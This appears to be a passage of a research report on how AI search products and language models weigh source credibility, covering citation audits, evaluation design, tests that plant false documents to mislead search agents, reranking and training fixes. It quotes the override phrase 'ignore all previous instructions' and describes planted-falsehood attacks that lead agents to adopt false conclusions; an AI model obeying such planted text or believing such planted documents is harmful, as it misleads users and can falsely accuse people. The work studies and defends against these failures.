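Citation counts alone don't show which sources an AI search product favors, because they also depend on how many pages of each kind it retrieved. Suppose a product retrieves 20 Reddit pages and five government pages, and cites four of each. The two kinds of source have equal citation shares, but the product cited 80% of the government pages and only 20% of the Reddit pages. An auditor needs the list of retrieved pages to calculate these rates, and most products don't show it. Even then, the higher rate may not reflect a preference for government sources, since those pages may have answered the question better.

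A citation may also have little to do with the answer. DeepSeek and Yuanbao mark which sentences their sources support, but Zhen and colleagues found that 39% of the sources these two products listed were not marked in the text. Conversely, 13% of the brand mentions in answers from all four products matched nothing in the cited pages. Those names may have come from the model's memory or from pages it read but didn't list.

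A product may disagree with a source it cites, and citation counts don't capture this. One of the network's clients was a bicycle brand, and 188 accounts had published articles about it, many of which called it the "king" of a traditional ranking of bicycle makers. Gemini and Google's AI Overviews cited the same article from the network. Gemini repeated the claim, while AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the client's claim to commercial promotion.

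Counts are much better evidence of exposure. They show which sites the products send readers to, how few organisations supply most of the news, and whether a company favours its own pages. An auditor who keeps asking the same questions in the same way can also detect a sudden change, as Promptwatch may have done with Reddit.

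## Building an evaluation of credibility weighting

Audits show what AI search products cite, and laboratory experiments show how a label or a repeated report changes an answer. Neither measures how often a model reaches the correct conclusion when an institution and an outsider disagree about a real event. To measure that, an evaluator needs disputes that later evidence settled and the pages that were available before each dispute was settled.

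### Collecting the disputes

The following procedure would produce such a set.

1. Choose a subject and a period, such as disputed explosions in one country over six months. List every case in which an institution and an outsider give incompatible answers to the same factual question, before anyone knows who is right.
2. Save the pages that a search returns that day, and again a week later, with their text, dates, authors' names or handles, and order in the results. Save the outsider's earlier posts too, so that someone can compile a track record.
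3. Wait for evidence that is independent of both sides.
4. Sort the disputes into those where the institution was right, those where the outsider was right, and those that remain open.
5. Discard any dispute that the model can answer without the pages.
6. Give the model the saved pages several times, in different orders, and ask for an answer and a probability. Then change one thing, such as a source's name, and ask again.

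Independent evidence is the hardest part to obtain. In the depot story, a court-ordered laboratory report on the fragments could settle what caused the fire, but the port authority's own inquiry and the volunteer's second look at the same video could not. Even official agreement can fall short of independent evidence, since the investigators who confirmed Bellingcat's finding about the MH17 launcher had studied footage of the same convoy.

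A model can get a perfect score by always ignoring outsiders if they are wrong in every test case, or by always believing them if every case is a celebrated investigation. The test set should therefore include both kinds of case, along with unresolved disputes to identify models that always pick a side. The Brown University case would supply two good items, because the true report about the grey Nissan and the false accusation against the student both came from pseudonymous accounts.

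*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar balance, with the same question paired with a verified update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence, and a note of which source should prevail in each case. An evaluator can then tell whether a model changed its answer for a good reason or has just become easier to persuade.

The events must come after the model's training data ends, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. Shah and Ozgur (2026) checked for this in *Synthetic Web* by asking GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropping any that it answered correctly at least twice. That works for open questions, but a model guessing between two sides would get at least two of the four answers right 69% of the time. For a dispute, it is better to ask "What caused the fire?" than to offer a choice between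 a pump and a drone. The questions also go out of date, because a dispute that is new to one model may be in the training data of the next.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by case type | Share of correct answers, separately for disputes the institution won and disputes the outsider won | High in both |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome | Lower than the score for stating the same average probability every time |
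| Label effect | Change in probability when two sources' names swap places and the text stays the same | Small where readers can check the evidence, larger where they have only the source's word |
| Track-record effect | Change when the model sees a good record instead of a poor one | Close to the change that Bayes' rule gives |
| Copy and independence effects | Change after adding a copy, compared with adding an independent report | Near zero for the copy, a clear rise for the independent report |
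| Abstention | Share of answers that decline to choose | High where the evidence was insufficient, low elsewhere |
| False naming | Share of answers that link an innocent person to a crime, even with a hedge | As near zero as possible, without withholding well-established names |

The formula for the Brier score is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of disputes, pᵢ is the probability the model gives the outsider's claim in dispute i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better. A model that gives the drone strike a 57% chance scores 0.18 if there was a strike and 0.32 if there wasn't. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Confidence has to be measured separately because it can stay high while accuracy falls sharply, as Shah and Ozgur found when they planted a false article at the top of the search results.

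When a page offers only the source's word, a reliable source's name is useful evidence, so the label effect should not always be zero. Evaluators can also run the label swap on pages with coordinates and matching photographs to see whether the model relies less on the name when it has other evidence.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured how 13 models respond to a source's track record. In each invented scenario, two observers contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by the maximum of 100 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6. Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not change at all, although it could identify the observer with the better record 99.5% of the time, so testing only whether models can identify the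 more reliable observer would not have revealed this failure to use the record.

Zhang and colleagues did not define a right answer for these choices, but probability theory suggests one. If the two reports are otherwise equal and the model must choose, it should always pick the one from the observer with the better record, so GPT-6 Sol responded correctly. Exchanging the records should change a stated probability less than it changes a forced choice. If one of the two answers must be true, the records imply odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%, for the better observer's answer. Exchanging them should lower that to 12.5%, a change of 75 points. The change should be smaller if the model allows for luck in a record of only eight reports.

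The same models also received copied reports. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed choices by 2 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed them by 5.7. Replacing the shared observation with a separate one changed them by 58.7. These responses are close to ideal, but exchanging the track records changed the model's choices by less than one point. A combined score would hide that the model handles copies well but ignores track records. Making the observations independent changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points in this arrangement and by less than one point in another, so an evaluator should use several arrangements.

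A model can err by abstaining too often or too rarely. In one of Shah and Ozgur's examples, OpenAI's o1 made ten search and reading calls and then answered that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the information it needed. An evaluator should therefore compare a model's abstention rate on open disputes with its rate on disputes that the pages had enough evidence to settle.

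Models rarely name an innocent person, so measuring how often they do takes a large test. If a model names no innocent person in 200 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 in every million answers. The evaluator should replace real names with invented ones throughout the saved pages, so that the test doesn't spread accusations against real people. Some cases should contain a correct name backed by strong evidence, because otherwise a model that never names anyone gets a perfect score.

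### An example with 200 disputes

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 settled disputes, and the institution was right in 180 of them. One model always sides with the institution. Another weighs each case, but sometimes sides with the institution when it was wrong and sometimes against it when it was right.

| | Always sides with the institution | Weighs each case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the institution was right (180 disputes) | 180 | 162 |
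| Correct when the outsider was right (20 disputes) | 0 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Average of the accuracies for the two types | 50% | 75% |

The first model has higher overall accuracy, and the second has a higher average across dispute types. Neither measure accounts for how much harm an error does. Overall accuracy weights all errors equally, while the average gives an error nine times as much weight when the outsider was right, only because such disputes were one-ninth as common.

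Let *a* be the harm of following an outsider who is wrong, and *b* the harm of following an institution that is wrong. The second model's errors do 18*a* + 8*b* of harm, and the first model's do 20*b*, so the second is better only if *b* is more than 1.5 times *a*. *b* could easily be that large when residents say their tap water is contaminated and the utility calls it safe, because wrongly believing the residents may mean little more than buying some bottled water. It probably isn't when a forum names a culprit and the police say they have no suspect. Which model is better can therefore depend on the kind of question.

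The balance also depends on how often outsiders are right in ordinary use. If that share is *p* and each model keeps its accuracy on both types, the second model is better when:

*b* / *a* > (1 − *p*) / (6*p*)

If outsiders are right in 10% of disputes, following a wrong institution must be 1.5 times as harmful as following a wrong outsider before the second model is worth using. This ratio rises to 16.5 if outsiders are right in only 1% of disputes, and falls to 0.4 if they are right in 30%.

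The second model chose the outsider's side in 30 disputes and was right in 12 of them. Its choices are still informative, because the outsider was right in 40% of those disputes and in 5% of the other 170. Stated probabilities would preserve this information. Giving every outsider a 10% chance, which matches the overall proportion, produces a Brier score of 0.09. If the second model gave the outsider 40% in the 30 disputes and 5% in the rest, its score would improve to 0.074. But if it gave 90% to whichever side it chose, its score would be 0.114, worse than using the overall proportion alone.

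Twenty disputes are too few to measure accuracy well. If a model gets 12 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 39% to 78%. If it gets 60 of 100 right, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%.

### Tests that plant false information

Most existing tests of search agents plant a falsehood and count how often the agent accepts it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) created 5,933 false documents for 100 research tasks and added some of them to the material available to agents that search at length and write reports. The agents never reached the false conclusions without a planted document, but a single one led them to adopt those conclusions in 55% of reports on average.

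Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the planted documents came from a high-authority institution and in 46% when they came from a low-authority one. Documents written like scientific papers persuaded agents 61% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts. The gap between high- and low-authority sources was much larger for Google's Gemini Deep Research, at 54% versus 8%.

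This measures how much more readily a model accepts a falsehood when it comes from a prestigious source. But Zhu and colleagues planted no true documents from low-authority sources, so a model that distrusted all such sources would score better. Gemini's 8% might reflect good judgment, or a blanket distrust that would also make it reject the volunteer's analysis of the depot fire.

Several other tests share this limit or leave out the type of source. *SafeSearch* (2025) automatically generates unreliable websites and checks whether agents behave safely when they find them. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave misleading evidence to four models that had done well without it, and their accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. The test in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) mixes one correct document with false, outdated and irrelevant ones, but in a real dispute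 there may be no correct document yet. SealQA, which *Web$hell* (2026) describes, has 254 hard questions whose search results are conflicting, misleading or incomplete. Its accuracy scores do not show which kinds of source the model relied on.

Shah and Ozgur built a small invented web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites of known credibility. When they put one false article at the top of the results for the first search, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, although it could still read all the true articles. It searched and opened pages about as often as before. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable, but the human sample was small and covered only one of the four invented worlds. GPT-5 is now several generations old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

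One study suggests that models rely too much on the top result, but it tested the false article only in that position. Zhu and colleagues varied the position and found that it changed average adoption by less than two points. A false article may therefore have a similar effect lower in the list, although the two studies used different agents and tasks.

In the invented web, several independent articles support each true claim, while the false claim usually appears in only one. Corroboration is therefore a reliable guide there, as it often is in real life, but it fails when one outsider has seen something that nobody else has reported. A model that learned to reject every single-source claim would do well on this test, but it would have rejected the comment about the grey Nissan.

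### Tests that use real outsiders or reliability records

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, used Reddit posts written by real people. Their test, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and 16,331 related posts, and treats PolitiFact's verdicts as the truth. All eight models in the main test judged the claims less accurately when they retrieved posts than when they relied on memory.

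The posts were better than that result suggests. Of those that affected the verdict, 2,685 supported the right one and 1,812 were misleading, so about 60% helped. Zeng and colleagues showed each post to GPT-4 and labelled it misleading if GPT-4 then gave the wrong verdict, so an accurate post that GPT-4 misread would count as misleading. The labels also apply to posts, not accounts, so they don't measure whether a model gives more weight to an author with a good record.

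RAGuard also can't identify cases where an outsider was right and PolitiFact was wrong. A post that correctly disputed a PolitiFact verdict would count against its author. Such cases may be uncommon, but they are the ones an evaluation of credibility weighting most needs to include.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give more weight to more reliable news sites. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named site gave a certain figure, and measured how far the model's answer moved. They used 132 real sites with expert ratings. In matched comparisons, the 13 models' answers moved further for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, though both effects were very small.

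Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones, so an evaluator can't assume that a model that knows more will also weigh sources better. In a survey of 299 American users of language models, most agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources. The test of the models used only news sites, and the researchers assigned the figures to them artificially, so it does not measure whether trusting a good site leads to more correct answers.

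Some tests of conflicting documents label source quality. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), for example, does so for each document in its 736 examples. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle contradictions, treats all documents as equally reliable and acknowledges this as a limitation. It therefore doesn't distinguish a dispute between two laboratories from one between a laboratory and a conspiracy site.

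The closest existing tests cover different parts of the problem.

| Test | Who or what sets the truth | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A manual check against authoritative sources | Outsiders who are right |
| Shah and Ozgur | The design of the invented web | True claims that only one person has reported |
| Zeng and colleagues | PolitiFact | Authors' records, and errors by PolitiFact |
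| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Known statistics and facts | Citizen and pseudonymous sources |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nobody, in the tests of unresolved conflicts | Whether the model's choice was correct |

Schuster and colleagues, who did include social media users, have the same gap as Zhang and colleagues, because their facts were fictional.

### Asking models to rate news outlets

A simpler test asks models how credible a source is and compares the answers with expert ratings. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1 for each. The models' ratings agreed closely with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, but only moderately with the experts' ratings, at 0.50. Agreement among models is poor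 evidence that their ratings are accurate, because the models may have learned the same reputations from similar training texts.

Larger models more often declined to rate a site because they didn't know enough about it, and smaller ones more often made mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Declining is the better response to an unfamiliar source, but a score based only on completed ratings would not reward it. Only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models.

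Other studies, using far fewer outlets, found closer agreement with experts. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, found consistently high agreement for 47 American and German outlets. In *Brand-as-Memory*, one model's preferences among eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with expert ratings, but the margin of error ran from 0.26 to 1. Models are most likely to have seen published ratings for well-known outlets, so they may be recalling those ratings rather than assessing the outlets themselves, though recalled ratings may still be useful. Wenzel Neves and colleagues checked for this and found that one model's explanations named a rating organisation in 1.8% of cases.

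The expert ratings have problems of their own. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which many researchers use, combine factual accuracy with political bias, the outlet's web traffic and press freedom in its country, according to *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026). Two equally accurate outlets can therefore receive different scores if one has more web traffic or is based in a country with a freer press. Yang and Menczer used a list that combined six sets of ratings, which had largely agreed with one another. Combining ratings reduces the influence of any one formula, but not of assumptions that all six sets share.

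Outlet ratings, even accurate ones, are little help with pseudonymous sources. A weapons analyst who posts original photographs on X, for example, has no site of their own to rate. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that NewsGuard scores whole sites rather than the accuracy of individual articles, and that such scores can't assess a text-only post. The same problem arises on Telegram, where *The Tag is the Signal* (2026) needed human labels for messages without links.

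A model that rates a source well may also still weight it badly. Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before reconsidering their answers. The models' ratings correlated with the experts' scores at 0.41, but how far the models then changed their answers correlated with their own ratings at only 0.46. The models partly misjudged the sites and partly failed to act on their own judgment, and an evaluation that checks only the ratings would miss the second problem.

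### Who decides what was true

Institutions write most of the records that settle disputes, so a careless evaluator could build a test in which institutions win by definition. In 18 of the 200 disputes, the second model sided with the outsider but the evaluator decided in the institution's favour. If four of those verdicts were wrong, the second model would overtake the model that always follows the institution on overall accuracy, with 178 correct answers to 176.

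The method of checking claims can introduce the same bias. Zhu and colleagues counted a claim as false if authoritative evidence contradicted it or the authoritative record showed that what it described did not exist. That works for an invented clinical trial, which ought to appear in a register, but it would be dangerous for breaking news, where an outsider's discovery is often too new to be in the official record.

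A partial remedy is to decide before the test which kinds of evidence can settle a dispute, then have several judges apply that standard to statements with the sources' names removed. The judges should include people who tend to trust institutions and people who tend not to. If they disagree, the dispute stays open. The evaluator should publish the evidence behind each verdict and recalculate the scores with the most doubtful verdicts reversed. If the models' ranking changes, the evaluator can't conclude from the test which is better. Judges will still recognize famous cases with the names removed, which is another reason to use ordinary ones.

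### Choice of cases, hindsight and changing search results

An evaluator who lists disputes before they are resolved can't choose only famous successes or notorious hoaxes, but the list may contain few disputes in which the outsider was right. The evaluator can add more of these from other periods, provided that a fixed rule selects them, such as taking every official correction published in a given year. The added cases help measure a model's accuracy when the outsider is right, but the evaluator can estimate how often outsiders are right only from the original list.

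The added cases shouldn't come from only a few well-known groups. If most are Bellingcat investigations, a model can score well by giving high credibility to anything attributed to Bellingcat. Swapping the source labels would reveal this.

Once the outcome is known, a lucky answer can look well reasoned. A model that declared John's comment about the Nissan true on the night he posted it would have been right, but for poor reasons. To check for this, the evaluator can ask people who don't know the outcome to read the saved pages and give their own probabilities. If the model is far more confident than these readers, its answer should point to evidence they missed. The final outcome still matters, because the readers may share the model's biases. Brier scores over many disputes show whether the model's probabilities or the readers' were more accurate.

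Saved pages can also reveal the answer. A newspaper may have updated its article at the same address, or an archived page may include a sidebar with later headlines. Evaluators should search each saved page for later dates and for terms that came into use only after the dispute was resolved.

Live search creates a different problem, because the same question can return different pages an hour later and will eventually return the question's resolution. A fixed collection of pages avoids this. Shah and Ozgur's search tool always returns the same results for the same query, and Song and colleagues replayed saved result lists with the source names hidden. But a fixed collection may exclude pages that a better query would have found, so it tests how a model weighs sources more than how it looks for them.

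An evaluation of a finished product therefore needs a second part. The evaluator asks the product about current disputes using the live web, repeats each question many times and saves every page the product shows. The evaluator can score the answers only once independent evidence is available. If the product does well on the saved pages and badly on the live web, the fault probably lies in its queries, index or ranking. If it does badly on both, the model is probably weighing the sources poorly.

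## Improving how models weigh sources

Most developers will start by rewriting a product's instructions, because this can be done in minutes. Changing what the search returns takes more work, and retraining requires access to the model's weights, which a company building on someone else's model usually lacks.

### Instructions

Schuster and colleagues found that a repeated social media post could outweigh a government source. They then added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to identify which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence its choice. The instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to its original ranking of sources. A shorter version that mentioned only credibility worked slightly less well.

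Telling a model to ignore a source achieves even less, as Khan and colleagues found with news outlets. Song and colleagues tried a more specific instruction on five models. Each model chose between two equally suitable products, one from a retailer it preferred and one from a retailer it avoided. The user had set a price limit, but the product descriptions often omitted the price. The table shows how often the model chose the preferred retailer's product and by how many percentage points each intervention changed that rate.

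| Model | Without intervention | Told that the web address says nothing about price | Told that the other retailer is usually cheap | Same suitable price added to both products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | −1.1 | −17.1 | −3.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | +1.0 | −12.5 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | −0.6 | −7.4 | −17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | +1.3 | −22.5 | −2.8 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | −0.1 | −11.8 | −28.3 |

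Telling the model that the address was uninformative had almost no effect. Praising the retailer the model avoided worked better, but this replaces one preconception with another that may be false, and the developer has to know in advance which retailer to praise. A sensible developer would not write the equivalent prompt for news, which would say that forum users are usually right.

Telling a model what to look for is more promising. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Telling it to prioritise fast delivery raised its choice of the fastest seller from 54% to 69%. A prompt for the depot story could similarly tell the model to consider whether the author saw the fire and whether a reader can check the location. This suggestion extrapolates from shopping tasks, and judging evidence is harder than comparing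 prices.

Telling a model not to base its verdict on source labels can make the labels influence the verdict more. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labelled with its source's reliability. Their rule was that the text should decide the verdict, while the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence. They then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the text. Among confident answers, a small model trained for fact-checking changed its verdict in 8.9% of cases with a neutral prompt and 20.0% with a prompt that stated the rule.

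This is less of a failure than it looks, because nearly all of the changes under the second prompt were to or from "not enough information". The prompt had also advised the model not to commit itself when only low-trust evidence was available, so the model was partly following instructions. Reversals between "supports" and "refutes" accounted for about 2 percentage points with the neutral prompt and 1.4 with the rule.

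### What developers tell their models about sources

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI first, then developers, then users. Text from tools, including web pages, has "No Authority" unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it some. If a page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the model should not obey them.

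This protects a model from hijacking but doesn't help it decide what to believe. The port authority's statement and the forum rumour have equally little authority to give orders, but one may be much better evidence than the other. The document does list "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an error a model might make, and recommends expressing uncertainty. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow it.

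According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "who's edward crabtree?", which Grok answered incorrectly after the Bondi attack, is a good test of such a policy.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. In instructions published in July 2025, xAI told Grok to seek sources representing all sides and to assume that subjective views in the media are biased. Such general instructions leave the model to decide which websites are unreliable, and its existing preferences will probably shape that decision.

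### Missing facts and track records

If a model guesses from a source's name because it lacks a fact, supplying that fact should help. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference in all five models (last column of the table). The reduction was large in Tulu-3-8B but small in Qwen3.5-27B, which still chose the preferred retailer about 94% of the time, so missing information explains only part of the preference.

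For news, the missing facts include when a photograph was taken, where the author was and how the author knows what they report. A product can often supply these facts by opening the whole page instead of passing on a short extract. This takes time and computing power, and it can't help when nobody has published the fact. In that case, it is better for the model to tell the reader what is missing than to rely on the source's reputation instead.

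Another missing fact is the author's track record. For the pseudonymous weapons analyst, a useful entry would be "40 weapon identifications: 12 right, 2 wrong, 26 unchecked", with a note that the analyst has no record on insurance fraud. Some models can use such a record well, as GPT-6 Sol did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but others don't use it.

It is less clear who should keep the record. Investigators might leave out their failures. A social media platform has the posts but earns money from popular accounts. An AI company could compile records automatically, but outsiders would find it hard to check a private score used to decide who gets heard. A university or a group of fact-checkers seems the best choice, provided it publishes its rules, lists the unchecked claims and lets authors challenge a verdict.

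Such a body would still depend on institutions for much of its evidence. It would also put the people it rates at risk, because collecting everything a pseudonymous author has written makes the author easier to identify. The public record could therefore list only the claims needed to verify the score, without biographical details.

Judging sources by their records favours people who already have one. John, the witness in the Brown University case, would have had no record of solving crimes. For someone like him, the entry should read "no record", and the model should assess what he reported. Giving him a low score would repeat the mistake of the Army captains who treated an unknown source as a bad one.

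### Reliability in search and ranking

Credibility-aware retrieval uses a source's reliability to decide which pages the model reads. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a very simple version:

score = similarity to the query × weight for the type of source

The hand-set weights were 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.35 for unknown sources. In a collection of 120 health documents, the share of relevant pages among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading pages fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The test was small, and the misleading pages all carried low-weight labels. An attacker who gave a page a false government label could avoid the low weight.

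The formula would also work badly for the depot story. Similarity can't exceed 1, so a user's post can score at most 0.40. Any government page with a similarity above 0.44 would outrank the post, even if the post contained a video of the strike. Such a strong preference may suit questions about drug doses. For breaking news, a developer could reserve some places in the results for original eyewitness material and rank the rest by source.

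Software can also estimate the weights instead of taking them from a fixed list. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this with truth discovery, the repeated weighted voting described earlier. The system first looks for an answer to the same question in each source separately.

In one example, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 said that a television series would return in November 2018, and a third, with a reliability of 0.89, said November 2017. A simple vote gave 2018, but the weighted vote gave the correct answer, 2017.

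Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on a breaking-news account on X. Of its 244 posts from early January 2025, 180 (74%) were true, while the system estimated 66%. It judged about 80% of the individual posts correctly, only a modest improvement on the 74% it would have scored by calling every post true. The method did much better on two politicians, whose claims other sources had covered more thoroughly. It is therefore weakest on fresh reports, where a model most needs help judging an outsider.

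Consulting every source separately also requires processing a lot of text. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, using only the four most reliable ones with relevant information cut the amount of text processed by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But a new source would rarely be among those four. The reliability estimates need regular updates, and a hacker who took over a reliable account would have its weight until the next update.

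*ReliableRAG* (2026) instead has a separate model score each document's credibility from 0 to 10, so a careful post on a poor site could still score well. In its idealised test, Wikipedia pages get a 10 and invented false pages get a 1. Because the test is designed so that credibility matches truth, it can't show what happens when an official statement is false.

### Rating lists

Many systems take their reliability labels from published lists. Su and colleagues combined ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a manual list of about 150 websites, and rules based on web address endings. Such lists take little effort to use, give consistent labels, and can flag known hoax sites. But they also pass on their makers' errors, and they give each site a single rating, which is a serious problem on social media.

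One claim in their test was that people at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis did not practise social distancing. The evidence against it included a Facebook page reporting that the church's senior pastor had referred to social distancing. The model accepted the false claim with 95% confidence when Facebook was labelled "low", but rejected it with the same confidence when only the label was changed to "high".

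Labels had a better effect on caution. In 49 of 50 comparisons, models became less confident and asked for more evidence when trust fell, and did the opposite when it rose. But changing the labels alone altered 4% to 23% of confident verdicts in the Qwen3 models, and up to half in another fact-checking model.

The rule that labels should never affect the verdict is too strict for some cases. If two pages contradict each other and neither offers evidence beyond its author's word, the model should favor the more reliable source. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible, but they argue that such rules wouldn't justify many of the reversals. In the small fact-checking model, 74% of the reversals occurred in sets of sources where the swap lowered every "high" label at once. This doesn't fully support their argument, because these sets could also contain sources with medium or unknown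 ratings, which the swap left unchanged.

A developer could have the model respond to a low rating by opening the page and looking for confirmation, and let the rating influence the conclusion only when nothing else can be checked. For sites such as Facebook, the rating should apply to the account where possible.

### Tracing copies to their origin

Before the model reads the results, a system can group reports that share an origin. It would look for the earliest version and note who saw the event and which photographs each report uses. Seven newspaper articles about the depot would then become one entry that reads "one unnamed dock worker heard an engine; seven newspapers repeat this". This may work better than warning the model about shared sources, because Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to such a warning.

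Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment, where the copies were identical. Real articles rarely match exactly. They also argue that a system shouldn't delete copies without considering the source. A system that kept only the highest-ranked version could keep the newspaper's article and discard the original post with the full set of photographs. The merged entry should therefore link to the original and record any checks that later publishers made.

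A system that groups reports by origin can count a copy as independent support or merge two independent reports into one. When it is unsure, it should tell the user that the reports may be independent or may share an origin. If the reports accuse a person, however, it is safer to assume they share an origin.

A system should also count coordinated accounts as one source. It can look for accounts that publish at the same times or promote the same clients. It shouldn't remove them, because volunteers sharing an appeal from the Sedition Hunters may look coordinated too, and the appeal could still be accurate.

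### Training

Training can reduce repetition bias further than a prompt does. Schuster and colleagues started with two copies of Gemma-3-4B. One, the teacher, stays unchanged. The other, the student, sees each pair of conflicting tables with and without a repeated table. In both cases it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gave without the repetition. The training minimises this quantity:

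loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same:

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The first term keeps the student close to the original model (the teacher) when nothing is repeated, and the second penalises changes in the student's answer caused by repetition. Suppose the teacher gives the registry's date a probability of 0.62. The student also gives it 0.62 when the social media post appears once, but only 0.30 when the post appears twice. The first term is zero and the second adds about 0.17 to the loss. If the student's probability drops only to 0.55, the second term adds less than 0.01.

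The training examples used newspapers and named people as sources, while the test used governments and social media users, so the student model could not simply memorise the source types. In tests comparing a government source with an unsourced table, the training and a prompt to assess credibility together cut repetition bias by 79.2%, from 45.9 percentage points to 9.55. The student kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. In tests comparing governments with social media users, repetition bias fell by 78.3%, while the preference for governments rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

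Each training run took less than an hour on one graphics card. But the result comes from one small model answering questions about tables, and larger models reading ordinary articles may respond differently. The method also preserves the teacher's ranking of sources, sensible or not. A model trained only on copied reports might learn to ignore a second, independent report. Adding independent reports to the training data, with a higher target probability when they agree, should reduce that risk.

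Training can also create source preferences. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using invented retailers such as Kelto and Varnis. The correct answer always depended on which product met the user's requirements. In one version of the data, Kelto sold the better product in 80% of pairs. After training, when two products were equally good, the models chose the favoured retailer's product 70% to 75% of the time across the invented retailers. When each retailer sold the better product equally often in training, the models chose between them about equally.

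Balanced training also reduced the models' existing preference for Amazon, which they chose over three rivals in 54% to 63% of equal pairs before training and in 50% to 52% afterwards. A developer training a model on news disputes could likewise include as many cases won by outsiders as by institutions.

If institutions are right more often, balancing deprives the model of a useful starting assumption. The developer can restore it by telling the model how often each type of source has been right on that kind of question. An explicit figure is easier to check and update than a preference hidden in the model's weights.

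Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't prevent this problem. When Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that way, the share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. In their training data, the evidence refuted every claim with a low-trust source, which may have taught the model a shortcut.

They then showed the model each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this lowered the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% without reducing accuracy, but it didn't reduce outright reversals. It had no detectable effect in the 8-billion-parameter model. Swapping labels in training is a reasonable idea, but the results so far are weak.

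### A stricter rule for naming private people

Better weighting will still leave some errors, and a false accusation does enough harm to justify a separate rule. A model should link a private person to a crime only when there is a formal charge, a court record or equally strong evidence that is independent of the accusation. A detention isn't enough, since police in the Brown case held a man and then released him. A large number of posts isn't enough either. The same standard applies when the model adds "allegedly".

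A product can enforce this by checking each draft answer for private people's names next to accusations, then removing any name without adequate support. The check adds a short delay and will sometimes remove a correct name, which can protect a guilty person. The answer can still describe the alleged act and the evidence, however. The rule needn't cover public figures accused of misusing their power, and it should allow an exception when police name an armed suspect who is still at large.

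The rule must still allow corrections. If a user had asked whether the accused Brown student was the gunman, the model should have reported that Rhode Island's attorney general had rejected the claim. It would have had no reason to add a photograph or other personal details.

### A worked answer

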